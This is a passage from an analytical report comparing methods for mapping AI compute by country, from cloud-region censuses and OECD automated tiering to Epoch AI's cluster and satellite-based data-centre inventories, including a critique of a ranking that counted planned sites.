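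If this reading is right, only six regions worldwide lacked American chips. The NZ Herald reports that all but three of the Chinese-run regions abroad used Nvidia chips. If those three offered Chinese chips instead, at least 19 of the 22 regions inside China were still renting out American chips two years after Washington began to restrict their sale. Chinese companies had bought many of these chips before the restrictions took effect. Some regions may also have offered both American and Chinese chips, which a single percentage would not show.

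This further weakens the idea of two camps, because a country that rented compute from a Chinese provider at the end of 2024 would usually have been renting American hardware.

Only the United States and China hosted accelerators from domestic suppliers. The number of countries that qualify therefore shrinks sharply from one level to the next:

| Level | What a country needs | Countries that qualify |
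|---|---|---|
| Territory | An accelerator-enabled region on its soil | 33 |
| Territory, for training | A region with training-relevant chips | 24 |
| Provider | A region on its soil that a domestic company runs | United States, China and a handful in Europe |
| Chip maker | Accelerators from a domestic supplier | United States and China |

The third level is based on the company that sells the chip, not the factory that makes it. Taiwan produces the vast majority of Nvidia's chips, so the United States also depends on a foreign territory for its supply. The United States would be in a much weaker position if a fourth level covered manufacturing.

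### Why some reports say 32 countries

Accounts of the same census differ on the number of host countries. The NZ Herald and Keegan give 32, as does *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. ITPro and Voronoi give 33. Deloitte quotes the study as giving 34.

Hong Kong may explain part of the difference. The first census gave it a separate row, and if the second did the same, a journalist who counted it as part of China would have counted one country fewer. That would explain the gap between 34 and 33 or the gap between 33 and 32, but not both. Voronoi's chart labels China and Hong Kong together and still refers to 33 nations, which makes it harder to tell which gap Hong Kong might explain.

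The team may also have revised the paper, which appeared on SSRN, a website where researchers post drafts and can replace them later. The ITU cites a version dated 20 June 2025 for its count of 32 countries, while Deloitte cites one dated 24 June for its count of 34. Neither explanation is certain.

The best figure is 33 countries, because its breakdown adds up, with 24 that have training-relevant chips and nine that have only inference chips. ITPro, Voronoi and Deloitte agree on the 24, so the dispute is over one or two countries at the bottom of the list.

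### What changed since 2023

Set side by side, the two censuses show growth almost everywhere except in China:

| | October 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | 6 | 9 |
| Chips recorded | 5, all Nvidia | More, including Chinese designs |
| Cloud regions | 187 | 225 |
| Accelerator-enabled regions | 101 | 132 |
| Host countries | 30 | 33 |
| Countries with training-relevant chips | 17 | 24 |
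| Countries with inference chips only | 13 | 9 |
| Regions in the United States | 22 | 26 |
| Regions in China | 27 | 22 |
| Regions in the European Union | 9 | 27 |

(The rows for the United States, China and the European Union count accelerator-enabled regions. The European figure for 2023 is the corrected one.)

Much of this growth could come from the wider search rather than new hardware, because adding providers and chips to a census can only raise its totals. A region that offered only Huawei's chips would have been recorded as a "no" in 2023 and could have become a "yes" in 2025 even if no company had installed new chips there.

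The new providers had little effect on the worldwide total, because they ran only six of the 132 regions. Without them, the total still rose from 101 to 126. The effect of the longer chip list is harder to separate out, including in the rise from 17 to 24 countries with training-relevant chips. Some of the added countries may have acquired better hardware and others may have been counted because the definition widened, but the figures do not show how many of each there were.

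In the European Union the total tripled, from nine regions to 27. The three European companies account for at most six of the 18 additional regions. Germany had five cloud regions of any kind in the first census and seven with accelerators in the second, so at least two of the seven either opened after October 2023 or belonged to a company that the first census left out. The German company Hetzner is an obvious candidate for such a company.

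The new providers alone can't explain South Africa's rise, because American and Chinese companies ran all four of its regions. In 2023 it had one or two accelerator-enabled regions, none with anything better than a V100. By the end of 2024 it had training-relevant chips in two regions and inference chips in two more. Either the providers had upgraded their South African sites, or the first list had left out some of the chips already there. An upgrade is more likely for the two training regions, because the first list already included the A100 and H100, the Nvidia chips a provider would most likely have installed for training.

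A fall is easier to interpret. If the count drops even though the list of chips and providers grew, something counted before must be gone, unless the researchers also removed chips from the list or changed their definition of a region. The two clearest falls were in China and South America.

### China's fall from 27 to 22

China had more accelerator-enabled regions than the United States in 2023 but fewer at the end of 2024. The choice of providers cannot explain the change, since both censuses included Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. The treatment of Hong Kong cannot explain it either, because merging Hong Kong with China would have raised the Chinese total.

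The most likely cause is that the providers stopped renting out old chips in some regions. In 2023, 18 of China's 27 accelerator-enabled regions had V100s but no A100s, and by the end of 2024 the V100 was seven years old. An American provider that retires V100s can replace them with newer Nvidia chips, and the region still counts as accelerator-enabled. US export rules prevented Chinese providers from doing this, so they would have had to use chips they had bought earlier or switch to Chinese ones.

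The providers may also have kept scarce chips for themselves. Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei all develop their own AI models, so any of them might have moved its A100s from the rental catalogue to its own researchers. The region would then drop out of the census even though the chips were still there. A provider may instead have merged neighbouring regions, which would lower the count without changing what customers could rent. The published totals are consistent with all of these explanations and do not decisively favour one.

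None of these figures shows that China had less AI compute than before. A company that closed five small regions and opened one much larger one would have four fewer regions but could still have more compute. The figures do suggest that customers could rent accelerators from the big Chinese providers in fewer places within China.

### Three countries that left the map

In 2023, Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru each had one region with V100s, which made them part of the "Compute South". According to the second census, as quoted by ITPro, "only Brazil hosts public cloud AI compute" in South America. Since Argentina, Chile and Peru dropped out while the number of host countries rose from 30 to 33, at least six others must have joined.

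All six companies from the first census were also in the second, so the change cannot come from a provider leaving the sample. The chip list is also an unlikely cause. In the OECD's version of the method, which the same team developed, the V100 still counts as good enough for fine-tuning and inference, so a Chilean region with V100s would have counted as an inference region. The chip list could explain the change only if Hawkins and colleagues had dropped the V100 while adding other chips.

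Chile differs from the other two countries in its facilities and what the companies offered in them. BNamericas' *New public cloud regions coming to LatAm soon* counted 15 public cloud regions from major providers in Brazil, Mexico, Chile and Colombia after Microsoft opened its first Mexican region. Chile therefore still had cloud regions around the time of the second census. Huawei had opened one there in 2019, along with others in Brazil and Mexico, according to S&P Global. Chile probably lost the option to rent a GPU, rather than the regions themselves.

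Argentina and Peru are absent from the BNamericas list. It is unclear whether their regions closed between the two censuses or BNamericas left out small sites that the Oxford team had counted.

It makes commercial sense that Brazil is the only remaining host. S&P Global found in 2022 that cloud services cost about 10% less in Chile than in Brazil, but that Brazil, as the older market, had some services unavailable elsewhere in the region. A company with a limited number of GPUs for South America would probably put them where it already had the most customers.

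The change is small, at three of the 101 regions in the first census, but it looks large on a map because each of the three countries had only one accelerator-enabled region. Removing a single type of machine from one provider's Santiago catalogue would have been enough to move Chile from the "Compute South" to the "Compute Desert".

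## Automated counts from provider interfaces, and the map since 2025

Researchers who look up chips by hand every year or so are late to notice when a provider adds or drops a single type of machine, and they can rarely date the change. The OECD now uses software to look up chips on a regular schedule. It also counts in a smaller unit than the Oxford censuses do.

### From a manual method to an automated one

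The method began as a working paper by Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, with Celine Caira and Lucia Russo, which the OECD published in October 2025. The paper turns the Oxford procedure into steps that a statistical office could follow, using data on nine large cloud companies. The OECD preferred this method to the alternatives because the data are public, reliable and cheap to collect.

By April 2026 an automated version was running. Cloud companies let customers order machines through an API (application programming interface), a channel that software can use directly without anyone opening a website. According to the OECD, its software sends queries to each provider's API and works through these steps:

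1. Get the list of the provider's regions and availability zones.
2. For each zone, get the instances that customers can rent there.
3. For each instance, read the memory, the processor and the model of any accelerator.
4. Look up each accelerator in a list of rated chips, and give the zone the rating of its best one.
5. Add up the zones by country.

Some providers require an account, but the OECD uses no privileged access, so an outsider with ordinary accounts could repeat the count to check it.

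Counting zones shows differences within a region that counting regions misses. Only one of the three zones in Google's Frankfurt region had the H100. An Oxford census would give the whole region a single "yes", while the software rates each zone separately and records the chip only in that one.

Zones have no standard size either, and some regions have none at all. *These Two Regions Account For About 65% of the World's Cloud Data Centers* (Christian, 2023), an analysis for the research firm TeleGeography, counted every Microsoft region without zones as a single zone. It found that China had close to 140 zones in early 2023 and the United States had 110, while Japan, Australia and India had between 20 and 30 each. China led the United States by about a quarter in zones, compared with a third in regions in the first Oxford census, which covered a partly different set of companies. The choice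 of unit therefore seems to matter little for comparing the two largest hosts, but it could matter more for a country with only one or two regions.

### Which companies the software covers

In April 2026 the queries covered AWS, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Exoscale. The OECD planned to add Huawei, Oracle and CoreWeave.

Automation has therefore narrowed the coverage in some places. The automated count adds Baidu but omits Huawei, Hetzner and OVHcloud, which the second Oxford census included. Without Huawei, the count probably understates China, and it could miss any country where Huawei is the only large provider renting out accelerators. Without Hetzner and OVHcloud, the only European company left is Exoscale, which is Swiss, so the data would show no EU-owned cloud.

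The gaps also make it harder to follow changes over time, as did the different samples in the two Oxford censuses. Adding Huawei will raise China's total, and adding CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out GPUs, will probably raise the American one. The OECD advises caution in comparing versions of its data. A fair comparison would use only the companies present in both versions.

A second dataset allows that kind of comparison for zones, but not for chips. Lehdonvirta, Kässi and colleagues (2026) released a free table of availability zones by provider, country and year from 2006 to 2025 in the *Digital Economic Security Lab (DIESL) Data Repository*. It covers the same nine companies as the second census, including Huawei. Because the data are split by provider and year, researchers can tell whether a country gained zones because companies expanded there or because the sample grew to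 include another company.

### How the best chip decides a zone's tier

The OECD sorts chips into four tiers by the work they can do, based on documented capabilities and expert advice. Zones without GPUs go into a fifth class.

| Tier | Suitable for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training, fine-tuning and inference | Nvidia A100, H100 and B200, AMD MI300X, Google TPU v5p, AWS Trainium2 |
| 2 | Fine-tuning and inference | Nvidia V100, A10 and L4 |
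| 3 | Inference only | Nvidia T4, AWS Inferentia |
| 4 | No AI work | Nvidia P100 and P40 |

In mid-2026, Google's Council Bluffs region was Tier 1, Zurich was Tier 2, São Paulo was Tier 3, and Johannesburg had no GPUs.

Now take an imaginary country with four zones:

| Zone | Chips on offer | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A | H100, V100, T4 | Tier 1 |
| B | V100, T4 | Tier 2 |
| C | T4 | Tier 3 |
| D | None | No GPU |

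A zone's class depends only on its best chip, so zone A's V100 and T4 don't affect its class. Customers can rent a T4 in three of the four zones, but only one zone is in Tier 3. The OECD also counts the zones that offer each chip model, and that count would correctly be three for the T4.

The country has one Tier 1 zone. Its Tier 1 share, the number of Tier 1 zones divided by all its zones, is 25%. The two measures can rank countries in opposite orders:

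| Country | Zones | Tier 1 zones | Tier 1 share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country above | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| A small country with one well-equipped zone | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| A large country | 100 | 60 | 60% |

The small country has a higher share (100%) than the large country, which has 60 times as many training zones. The small country's single zone may contain a handful of H100s.

A share can also move in the wrong direction. Suppose a provider opens a fifth zone in the first country to host websites, without accelerators. The country's share falls from 25% to 20%, although it has lost no chips. If providers instead closed zones C and D, the share would double to 50%, although customers would have fewer places to rent chips. Ranking countries by share would favour those with few ordinary data centres.

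The count is the better guide to where developers can rent training chips, while the share is useful for judging how well equipped a country's cloud is relative to its overall size.

### Testing the tiers

Tier 1 includes some chips that few developers would choose for training a large model, such as Nvidia's A40, L40S and RTX 6000 Ada (a workstation card). Each has 48 GB of memory, three times as much as the version of the V100 that Google rents out, so it can hold a larger model. But large training runs depend on fast direct links between chips. The V100 has Nvidia's version of these links, while the L40S and RTX 6000 Ada lack it and the A40 can use it only in pairs.

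The V100's place in Tier 2 is also debatable. OpenAI trained GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, on a large cluster of V100s. In 2017, Google researchers trained the first Transformer, the design behind today's language models, on eight P100s, which are now in the tier for chips that cannot do AI work. The low ratings make sense as judgements about what a developer would want today, but they are wrong about what the chips can do.

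Under these rules, a zone with a single L40S counts as a training zone, but a zone with ten thousand linked V100s does not. Tier 1 also ranges from the A40 to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, whose memory is more than ten times as fast, so a country could upgrade from one to the other without changing tier. The OECD could fix much of this by splitting Tier 1 by the speed of the links between chips, which the makers publish.

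The OECD lists Google's TPU v3 under both Tier 1 and Tier 2, so the classification of a zone with no better chip depends on which entry the software reads.

In the first census's data, the number of "training" countries is two if the cutoff for a training chip is the H100, 17 if it is the A100 and 30 if it is the V100. The OECD keeps Oxford's 2023 cutoff by putting the V100 in Tier 2, but including the A40 and similar cards could add countries that the first census would have left out.

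The list covers many more chips than the five Nvidia ones in the first census. Its top tier includes several generations of TPU, Amazon's two Trainium chips, and chips from AMD, Intel and Tencent. Huawei's Ascend chips are still missing.

In 2023, the Oxford researchers found no provider renting out the A800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The OECD's software did find it, so at least one company, most likely a Chinese one, was listing it. The H800 is still absent from the list.

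The automated count depends on people to classify each new chip, and until they do, it may place the best-equipped zones incorrectly. The April 2026 list, for example, had no Rubin chips, which cloud companies began to rent out later that year.

### Listed chips and chips a customer can get

An API returns the machines that a provider lists, but customers may not be able to rent them in quantity. *Usability Evaluation of Cloud for HPC Applications* (2025) compared AWS, Azure and Google Cloud for scientific computing. The researchers wanted 256 GPUs of the newest generation, in 32 machines of eight, but could not get that many newer GPUs from any of the three. The only chip they could rent at that scale on every cloud was the V100, by then three generations old.

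This was one team running scientific programs, and a large customer with a long contract might have done better. But 256 chips is very few next to the clusters that developers use for leading models. The case also shows a weakness in the best-chip rule. A zone with a few H100s and hundreds of V100s goes into Tier 1 because of the H100s, which customers can hardly get, and its class doesn't reflect the V100s, which they can rent in bulk.

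Prices differ between zones as well. *SkyNomad* (2026) describes a system that moves long jobs between regions to find cheap "spot" instances, which are spare machines that a provider rents at a discount and can take back at any time. In simulations, a job cost $650 when it could run anywhere, $700 when it had to stay in the United States, $870 in Asia and $950 in Europe.

The gaps within Asia were larger. The system kept choosing a zone in Singapore, while a simpler scheduling rule always chose one in Delhi, where the job cost $3,038. A census would treat the two zones as equal if they listed the same chip, even though Delhi was a much worse place for a customer to rent.

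### What the OECD.AI Index does with the data

The OECD intended its cloud counts partly for use in a broader score. In February 2026 it released *The OECD.AI Index* (OECD, 2026), which combines existing and new indicators to compare how well countries are carrying out the OECD's recommendations on AI. The Index has 28 indicators in five policy areas: research and development, the wider ecosystem that AI depends on, governance, skills and jobs, and international cooperation. Compute fits best in the ecosystem area.

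The Index covers only OECD members, so it leaves out China, India, Singapore, Brazil and South Africa, all of which host accelerators. The OECD puts the indicators on a common scale, fills in missing values, weights the results and adds them up. If all 28 indicators had equal weight, a single compute indicator would account for less than 4% of a country's score. A mistake in one chip's tier would then hardly change the overall ranking, though it could matter greatly to a government that looked only at its compute score.

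A country with no cloud zones has no defined Tier 1 share, because the calculation would divide zero by zero. The right value is zero. Treating the share as missing data and estimating it from similar countries would credit the country with public cloud compute it doesn't have. In the first census, this would have affected the 16 OECD members that had no regions from the six providers.

### New regions in 2025 and 2026

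Cloud companies have been opening regions faster. S&P Global's *Hyperscalers continue global data center expansion despite geopolitical tensions* (2026) counts 15 regions opened by AWS, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, IBM and Alibaba in 2025, up from eight in 2024. The 15 include an AWS region in Germany that opened in January 2026. The companies' total of 238 regions is not comparable with the 225 in the second Oxford census, because S&P Global includes Oracle and IBM but not Huawei, Tencent or the European companies.

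Sorting the 15 by each country's group in the first census shows where the companies were building:

| Group in October 2023 | New regions | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Compute North | 4 | United States and Germany (AWS), Sweden (Google), Italy (Oracle) |
| Compute South | 8 | Mexico (AWS, Alibaba), Indonesia (Microsoft, Oracle), Taiwan and Thailand (AWS), Malaysia and Chile (Microsoft) |
| Compute Desert | 3 | Austria and Belgium (Microsoft), New Zealand (AWS) |

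More than half of the new regions were in countries that had offered nothing better than a V100 in 2023. Only Austria and New Zealand were new to the Oxford list of host countries, and Austria previously had no region from a hyperscale provider.

A new region does not necessarily have accelerators. S&P Global counts regions of every kind and thinks the companies had probably planned the new ones before the recent boom in AI investment. In the first census, 42% of regions outside China and the United States had at least one of the five chips. At that rate, about six of the 14 new regions outside the United States would have at least one. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the share of regions with accelerators rose worldwide between the two censuses.

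The answer would change little for Belgium, since Google already listed H100s there. Chile had dropped out of the count by the end of 2024, and Microsoft's region would restore it only if customers could rent accelerators there.

Two of the new AWS regions are hard to fit into any census. The American one is for classified government work, so ordinary customers cannot rent machines there. The German one is physically and logically separate from other AWS regions, and software that queries AWS with an ordinary account may not find it.

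Announced regions are an even less reliable guide. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) includes an inventory of AI infrastructure by country that lists "announced" regions in Malaysia and Indonesia alongside those already open. Many planned regions never open. Google has removed six places from its list of coming regions: Austria, Greece, Kuwait, New Zealand, Norway and Uruguay. It had already started building a data centre in Uruguay, but scaled the project down after protests over its water use during a drought. An API query avoids this problem because it returns only machines in regions that exist.

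The same inventory includes suppliers that the queries miss. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat has announced AI cloud infrastructure with Nvidia, and YTL has announced accelerator capacity in Malaysia. Neither company is in the Oxford or OECD samples, so both countries could gain modern chips without their classification changing.

Alibaba's website marks its Fuzhou and Nanjing regions as closing down but gives no date. This fits the idea that Chinese providers have been consolidating small regions, which is one possible reason China's count fell between the two Oxford censuses. The evidence is weak, though, because the two regions may not have had accelerators and were still listed after the second census.

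The next additions may come mostly from the Middle East and Africa, where the six companies plan to open seven of their 12 new regions for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Five Middle Eastern countries already have 16 regions between them, up from seven in 2021. In Africa, Oracle plans one region in Kenya and two in Morocco, which would be the first on the continent outside South Africa from any of the six. The OECD will leave all three out of its count, whatever chips they offer, unless it adds Oracle to its queries.

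## Inventories of clusters and data centres: how much compute, not just whether

The cloud censuses do not count chips. To estimate how much compute a country hosts, researchers have to find the machines and estimate how many chips each one contains. Their inventories also include private clusters and government supercomputers.

### Clusters in public reports

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, researchers at Georgetown University and Epoch AI listed every AI supercomputer they could find in public sources from 2019 to early 2025. A system qualified if it stood on one campus, used chips suited to AI and, when it started running, had at least 1% of the speed of the world's leading AI supercomputer. By March 2025 the minimum was about 2,000 H100-equivalents, or the combined speed of about 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

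The team searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", one 12-day window at a time, and ran further searches country by country. They used a language model to extract about 2,500 possible clusters from more than 20,000 web pages, then checked the clusters by hand. They added machines from the Top500 list and from papers about AI models, and two Chinese-language analysts searched for systems in China.

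This produced 825 entries. The team excluded 113 systems that were still only planned, 99 that fell outside its definition, 92 possible duplicates, 36 that might span several sites and 15 whose details were too doubtful. The country shares are based on the remaining 470.

In March 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of the recorded performance and China about 15%. The size of the gap depends on the numerical precision used to measure it, because chips work faster with less precise numbers and some gain more from this than others. On 16-bit numbers, the American machines were together about five times as fast as the Chinese ones. The team based its H100-equivalents on the least precise common format that each chip supports. The United States had 850,000 of these, nearly eight times as many as China's 110,000, and the European Union had 50,000.

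### What a sample of 10–20% can show

The researchers estimate that they found only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They found a larger share of the chips that owners like to advertise. They found between 20% and 37% of all the H100s made by the end of 2024, but less than 4% of Google's TPUs, which Google kept in its own data centres, and about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for China. They found 43% of Meta's H100s and none of Apple's. The first Oxford census also left out TPUs, so we learn little about Google's own hardware from either method.

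A small sample can still give the right country shares if it misses the same fraction of each country's compute. The team could test this only for China, where the research firm IDC publishes a national total. The inventory contained between 10% and 20% of that total in every year from 2020 to 2024, close to its worldwide coverage.

Even if the researchers found 20% of American compute but only 10% of China's, the United States would still have almost four times as much, with 4.25 million H100-equivalents to China's 1.1 million. Customs records, a separate kind of evidence, also indicate an American lead. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China.

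Figures for places with less compute are much less reliable. A single cluster in Norway, which is outside the European Union, now has about as much compute as the inventory recorded for the whole Union in March 2025. Including one missed site of that size would have roughly doubled the Union's total. Even China's share rose from about 20% in 2019 to 40% in early 2022, then fell to 15%, and the researchers could not tell whether the rise was real or came from gaps in their data.

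Outsiders cannot easily check the Chinese entries, because Epoch AI publishes them without names and rounds their figures to one significant digit. Its *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) explains that this is meant to protect its sources, since some Chinese websites had removed information, or replaced it with malware, after public reports cited them.

### Data centres seen from above

Epoch AI has since moved its effort to an inventory that starts with buildings. In late November 2026, its *AI Data Centers* database covered 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, which is the power available to the computers, excluding cooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. The range is wide partly because the world total is also an estimate.

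The work on each site goes roughly like this:

1. Find a candidate in news reports, company statements, permits or social media.
2. Locate it on satellite images. Rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse.
3. Estimate the IT power from the type, number and size of the cooling units, and check it against permits where they exist.
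4. Work out which chips the owner was probably buying about three months before the site opened, and how many of them that power could run.
5. Convert the chips to H100-equivalents.

For example, CoreWeave rents space in a 42-megawatt building in southern Norway. An Nvidia B200, with its share of the server and network around it, needs about 2.1 kilowatts, so the building can run about 20,000 of them. Each counts as roughly 2.5 H100s, which gives 51,000 H100-equivalents. These figures come from the copy of Epoch AI's data behind Globaia's interactive chart *The Build-out*. They depend on the assumption that CoreWeave uses the whole building.

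Images can also show whether a site is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes how analysts checked Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, for blurred fan blades, cars parked outside and water vapour above the cooling towers. At an Alibaba site in Zhangbei, near Beijing, snow lying in some of the fans suggested that those units were off.

The cooling estimates are good but not exact. At a Google data centre in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Across all sites, Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. Its analysts once wrongly estimated a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts because they mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard buildings can each hold tens of thousands of chips, but the cooling model does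 not work on them because they have no obvious fans outside. The database also misses many sites below 100 megawatts, which could add up to a lot of compute.

### From training-relevant to frontier-scale

Chip counts make it possible to estimate whether a country could host the training of a leading model. A training run's length is the number of operations it requires divided by the product of the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the fraction of that speed achieved in practice. An H100 can do about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* assumes that developers achieve 40% of the theoretical speed on average.

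Take a run of 10²⁶ operations. On 1,000 H100s, it would need

10²⁶ ÷ (1,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about eight years. On 100,000 H100s it would need 29 days. Most leading developers now train with 8-bit numbers, which the H100 handles twice as fast, but that halves both times and leaves the comparison unchanged.

A cloud region with 1,000 H100s is impressive by the standards of most countries, and in a census it gives its host the top rating. Nobody would train a leading model on it, because the model would be obsolete long before the run finished. The same calculation for sites running in 2026 gives:

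| Site | Host country | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | United States | 946 | 1,112,000 | 3 days |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle) | United States | 824 | 1,019,000 | 3 days |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | United States | 1,037 | 818,000 | 4 days |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | United States | 636 | 769,000 | 4 days |
| Horinger (Huawei) | China | 170 | 81,000 | 5 weeks |
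| Øvrebø (CoreWeave) | Norway | 42 | 51,000 | 8 weeks |
| Melbourne (Firmus) | Australia | 41 | 46,000 | 9 weeks |
| Zhangbei (Alibaba) | China | 169 | 32,000 | 13 weeks |

The times hold only if a developer can use every chip on one run and fast links join them all, which Epoch AI does not check. Slow links can be replaced for roughly 10–20% of a cluster's cost. Developers can also combine sites, as Google reportedly did for Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5, so a country's sites together may provide more compute for a single run than the table suggests.

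The Norwegian and Australian sites look respectable by this measure, but the computation used to train the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year. Between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned supercomputers were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. If that ratio still holds, a leading run in late 2026 would need about 110,000 H100-equivalents for months. Horinger falls somewhat short, although Epoch AI expects another building to bring it to 104,000 before the end of December. The other three sites outside the United States have less than half of what such a run needs.

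The table also shows why a site's power is a poor guide to its compute. Horinger and Zhangbei have almost the same power, but Horinger has two and a half times the compute, and the Norwegian site has more compute than Zhangbei with a quarter of the power. The Zhangbei estimate assumes about 213,000 H20s, chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market with about a seventh of the H100's raw speed. But the H20's fast memory lets it roughly match the H100 on some inference work, so Zhangbei may be much better suited to running models than to training them.

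### Data centres for every purpose

AI machines occupy only part of the large cloud companies' buildings. Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking of Hyperscale Data Center* (2026) ranks places by the total capacity of 21 large cloud and internet companies, including capacity used for storage, search and shopping. Twenty cities, regions and US states held 60% of that capacity in August 2026, and 15 of the twenty were in the United States. The two largest, Northern Virginia and Greater Beijing, together held 17%.

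Beijing ranks next to Northern Virginia as a data centre hub, but China has only 15% of recorded AI supercomputer performance. Chinese companies evidently know how to build and run enormous data centres, which suggests that they are short of advanced chips. The Horinger campus is consistent with this, since it is large and modern but has only about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2.

The ranking is also shifting in ways that a count of regions reflects only slowly. Dublin, Amsterdam and Singapore have slipped in the past two years because of local limits on building, though Ireland, the Netherlands and Singapore all did well in the first Oxford census. Tokyo and Sydney have dropped out of the top twenty since last year. Capacity in Texas grew by 71% over the year, about twice the world average of 36%. Synergy Research Group also names Johor in Malaysia and Jakarta in Indonesia among the fastest-growing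 markets.

### Where censuses and inventories disagree

The two methods give quite different pictures of several countries:

| Country | In the first census, October 2023 | In later inventories and reports |
|---|---|---|
| China | 27 accelerator-enabled regions, against 22 in the United States | 110,000 H100-equivalents recorded in March 2025, against 850,000 in the United States |
| Malaysia | Nothing better than a V100 | A 473-megawatt site, fifth in the world by IT power |
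| Finland | One region, no AI chips | A 75-megawatt AI data centre, plus the LUMI supercomputer |
| Norway | Cloud regions, no AI chips | 51,000 H100-equivalents at one site |
| United Arab Emirates | Three regions, no AI chips | A 200-megawatt first phase nearing completion, nothing confirmed running |

The sources disagree partly because they cover different dates. CoreWeave's Norwegian cluster started running in the summer of 2025, so a 2023 count could not have included it. For China, we can compare closer dates. At the end of 2024, the second census found 22 accelerator-enabled regions in China and 26 in the United States, so China had 85% as many. Three months later, the inventory recorded 13% as many H100-equivalents in China as in the United States. The inventory may well understate China's compute, but not by enough to close that gap, so a Chinese region typically held far less compute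 than an American one.

Finland shows a different weakness of the census. *Nebius to triple capacity at Finland data center to 75 MW* (Datacenter Forum, 2024) reported that the cloud company Nebius was making room for up to 60,000 GPUs at Mäntsälä, near Helsinki. *Nebius to build 310MW AI factory in Finland's Lappeenranta* (Pattanaik, 2026) reported that the Mäntsälä site reached 75 megawatts in early 2026. That is 1.25 kilowatts for each of 60,000 GPUs, well below the 2.1 that a B200 needs, so the site could reach that number only with chips that use less power. Even half as many would be a substantial cluster. The site belongs to the public cloud because Nebius rents out its machines, but neither Nebius nor CoreWeave was in either Oxford sample. Both Nordic countries could therefore stay in the "Compute Desert" however much these two companies built there.

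The Emirates are a weaker example than they first appear because Stargate UAE, a cluster near Abu Dhabi meant for OpenAI, was still under construction on 23 November 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* listed its current compute as zero. Epoch AI expected it to reach 200 megawatts and 253,000 H100-equivalents in December, about three times the size of Horinger, and 2 million H100-equivalents in early 2028, but its latest high-resolution image of the site was a year old.

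Other reports leave the date uncertain. In Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026), an executive at Khazna, the company building the site, said that both of the first buildings were enclosed and that customers would receive capacity that year, though Khazna has an interest in saying so. In October, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) described the first phase's progress as unclear. After Iranian strikes damaged two AWS data centres in the Emirates in March, the government began to rework the plan for the wider campus into a network of smaller sites, which are harder to destroy but less suited to large training runs.

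Inventories also have gaps, mainly in countries with little compute. South Africa had two regions with training-relevant chips at the end of 2024. If each had a few hundred H100s, both would fall below the threshold of about 2,000 H100-equivalents in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They would also be easy to miss on satellite images, since a few hundred chips need less than a megawatt. A census is the better source for such countries because it picks up even a handful of chips.

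Coverage of China is also poor. In September 2026, only three of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's database were Chinese, which Globaia attributes to the limits of open sources. The country totals therefore understate how many AI data centres China has.

An inventory also cannot show who is able to use a site. All the compute in Colossus 2 counts towards the American total, but an American university cannot simply rent part of it as it could rent a machine in an AWS region.

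### A ranking with more chips than the world had

TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* credits the United States with 39.7 million H100-equivalents, the United Arab Emirates with 23.1 million and China with 400,000. It uses Epoch AI's cluster dataset, which is also the source of the 75% and 15% shares. The ten countries in its table add up to 79 million H100-equivalents, more than five times the roughly 15 million that Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gave in November 2025 as the total ever delivered worldwide.

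The likeliest explanation is that the company counted planned sites. The full dataset includes clusters that exist only as announcements, with "Planned" in their status field, and the researchers had removed 113 of these before calculating shares. TRG Datacenters used 746 entries, many more than the 470 in the original analysis. Its own figures show that something had gone wrong:

| Country | AI chips | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per chip |
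|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 188,000 | 23.1 million | 123 |
| Saudi Arabia | 54,000 | 7.2 million | 133 |
| France | 989,000 | 2.4 million | 2.4 |
| China | 629,000 | 400,000 | 0.6 |

No chip on sale is equivalent to 123 H100s; a B200 counts as about 2.5. Many planned sites probably had a power figure but no chip count, so they added to the total of H100-equivalents but not to the total of chips. For systems several years away, Epoch AI also assumes that chips' speed per watt will keep improving by about 26% a year, so it counts each future megawatt as more compute than a megawatt in use today.

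Mistakenly counting planned clusters as operating ones favours countries that announce large projects. The Emirates' planned 5-gigawatt campus would account for most of the 6.4 gigawatts the table gives the country, and the ranking put China behind India, France and South Korea. Voronoi repeated the total, writing that the ten countries "operate" clusters equal to 79 million H100s.

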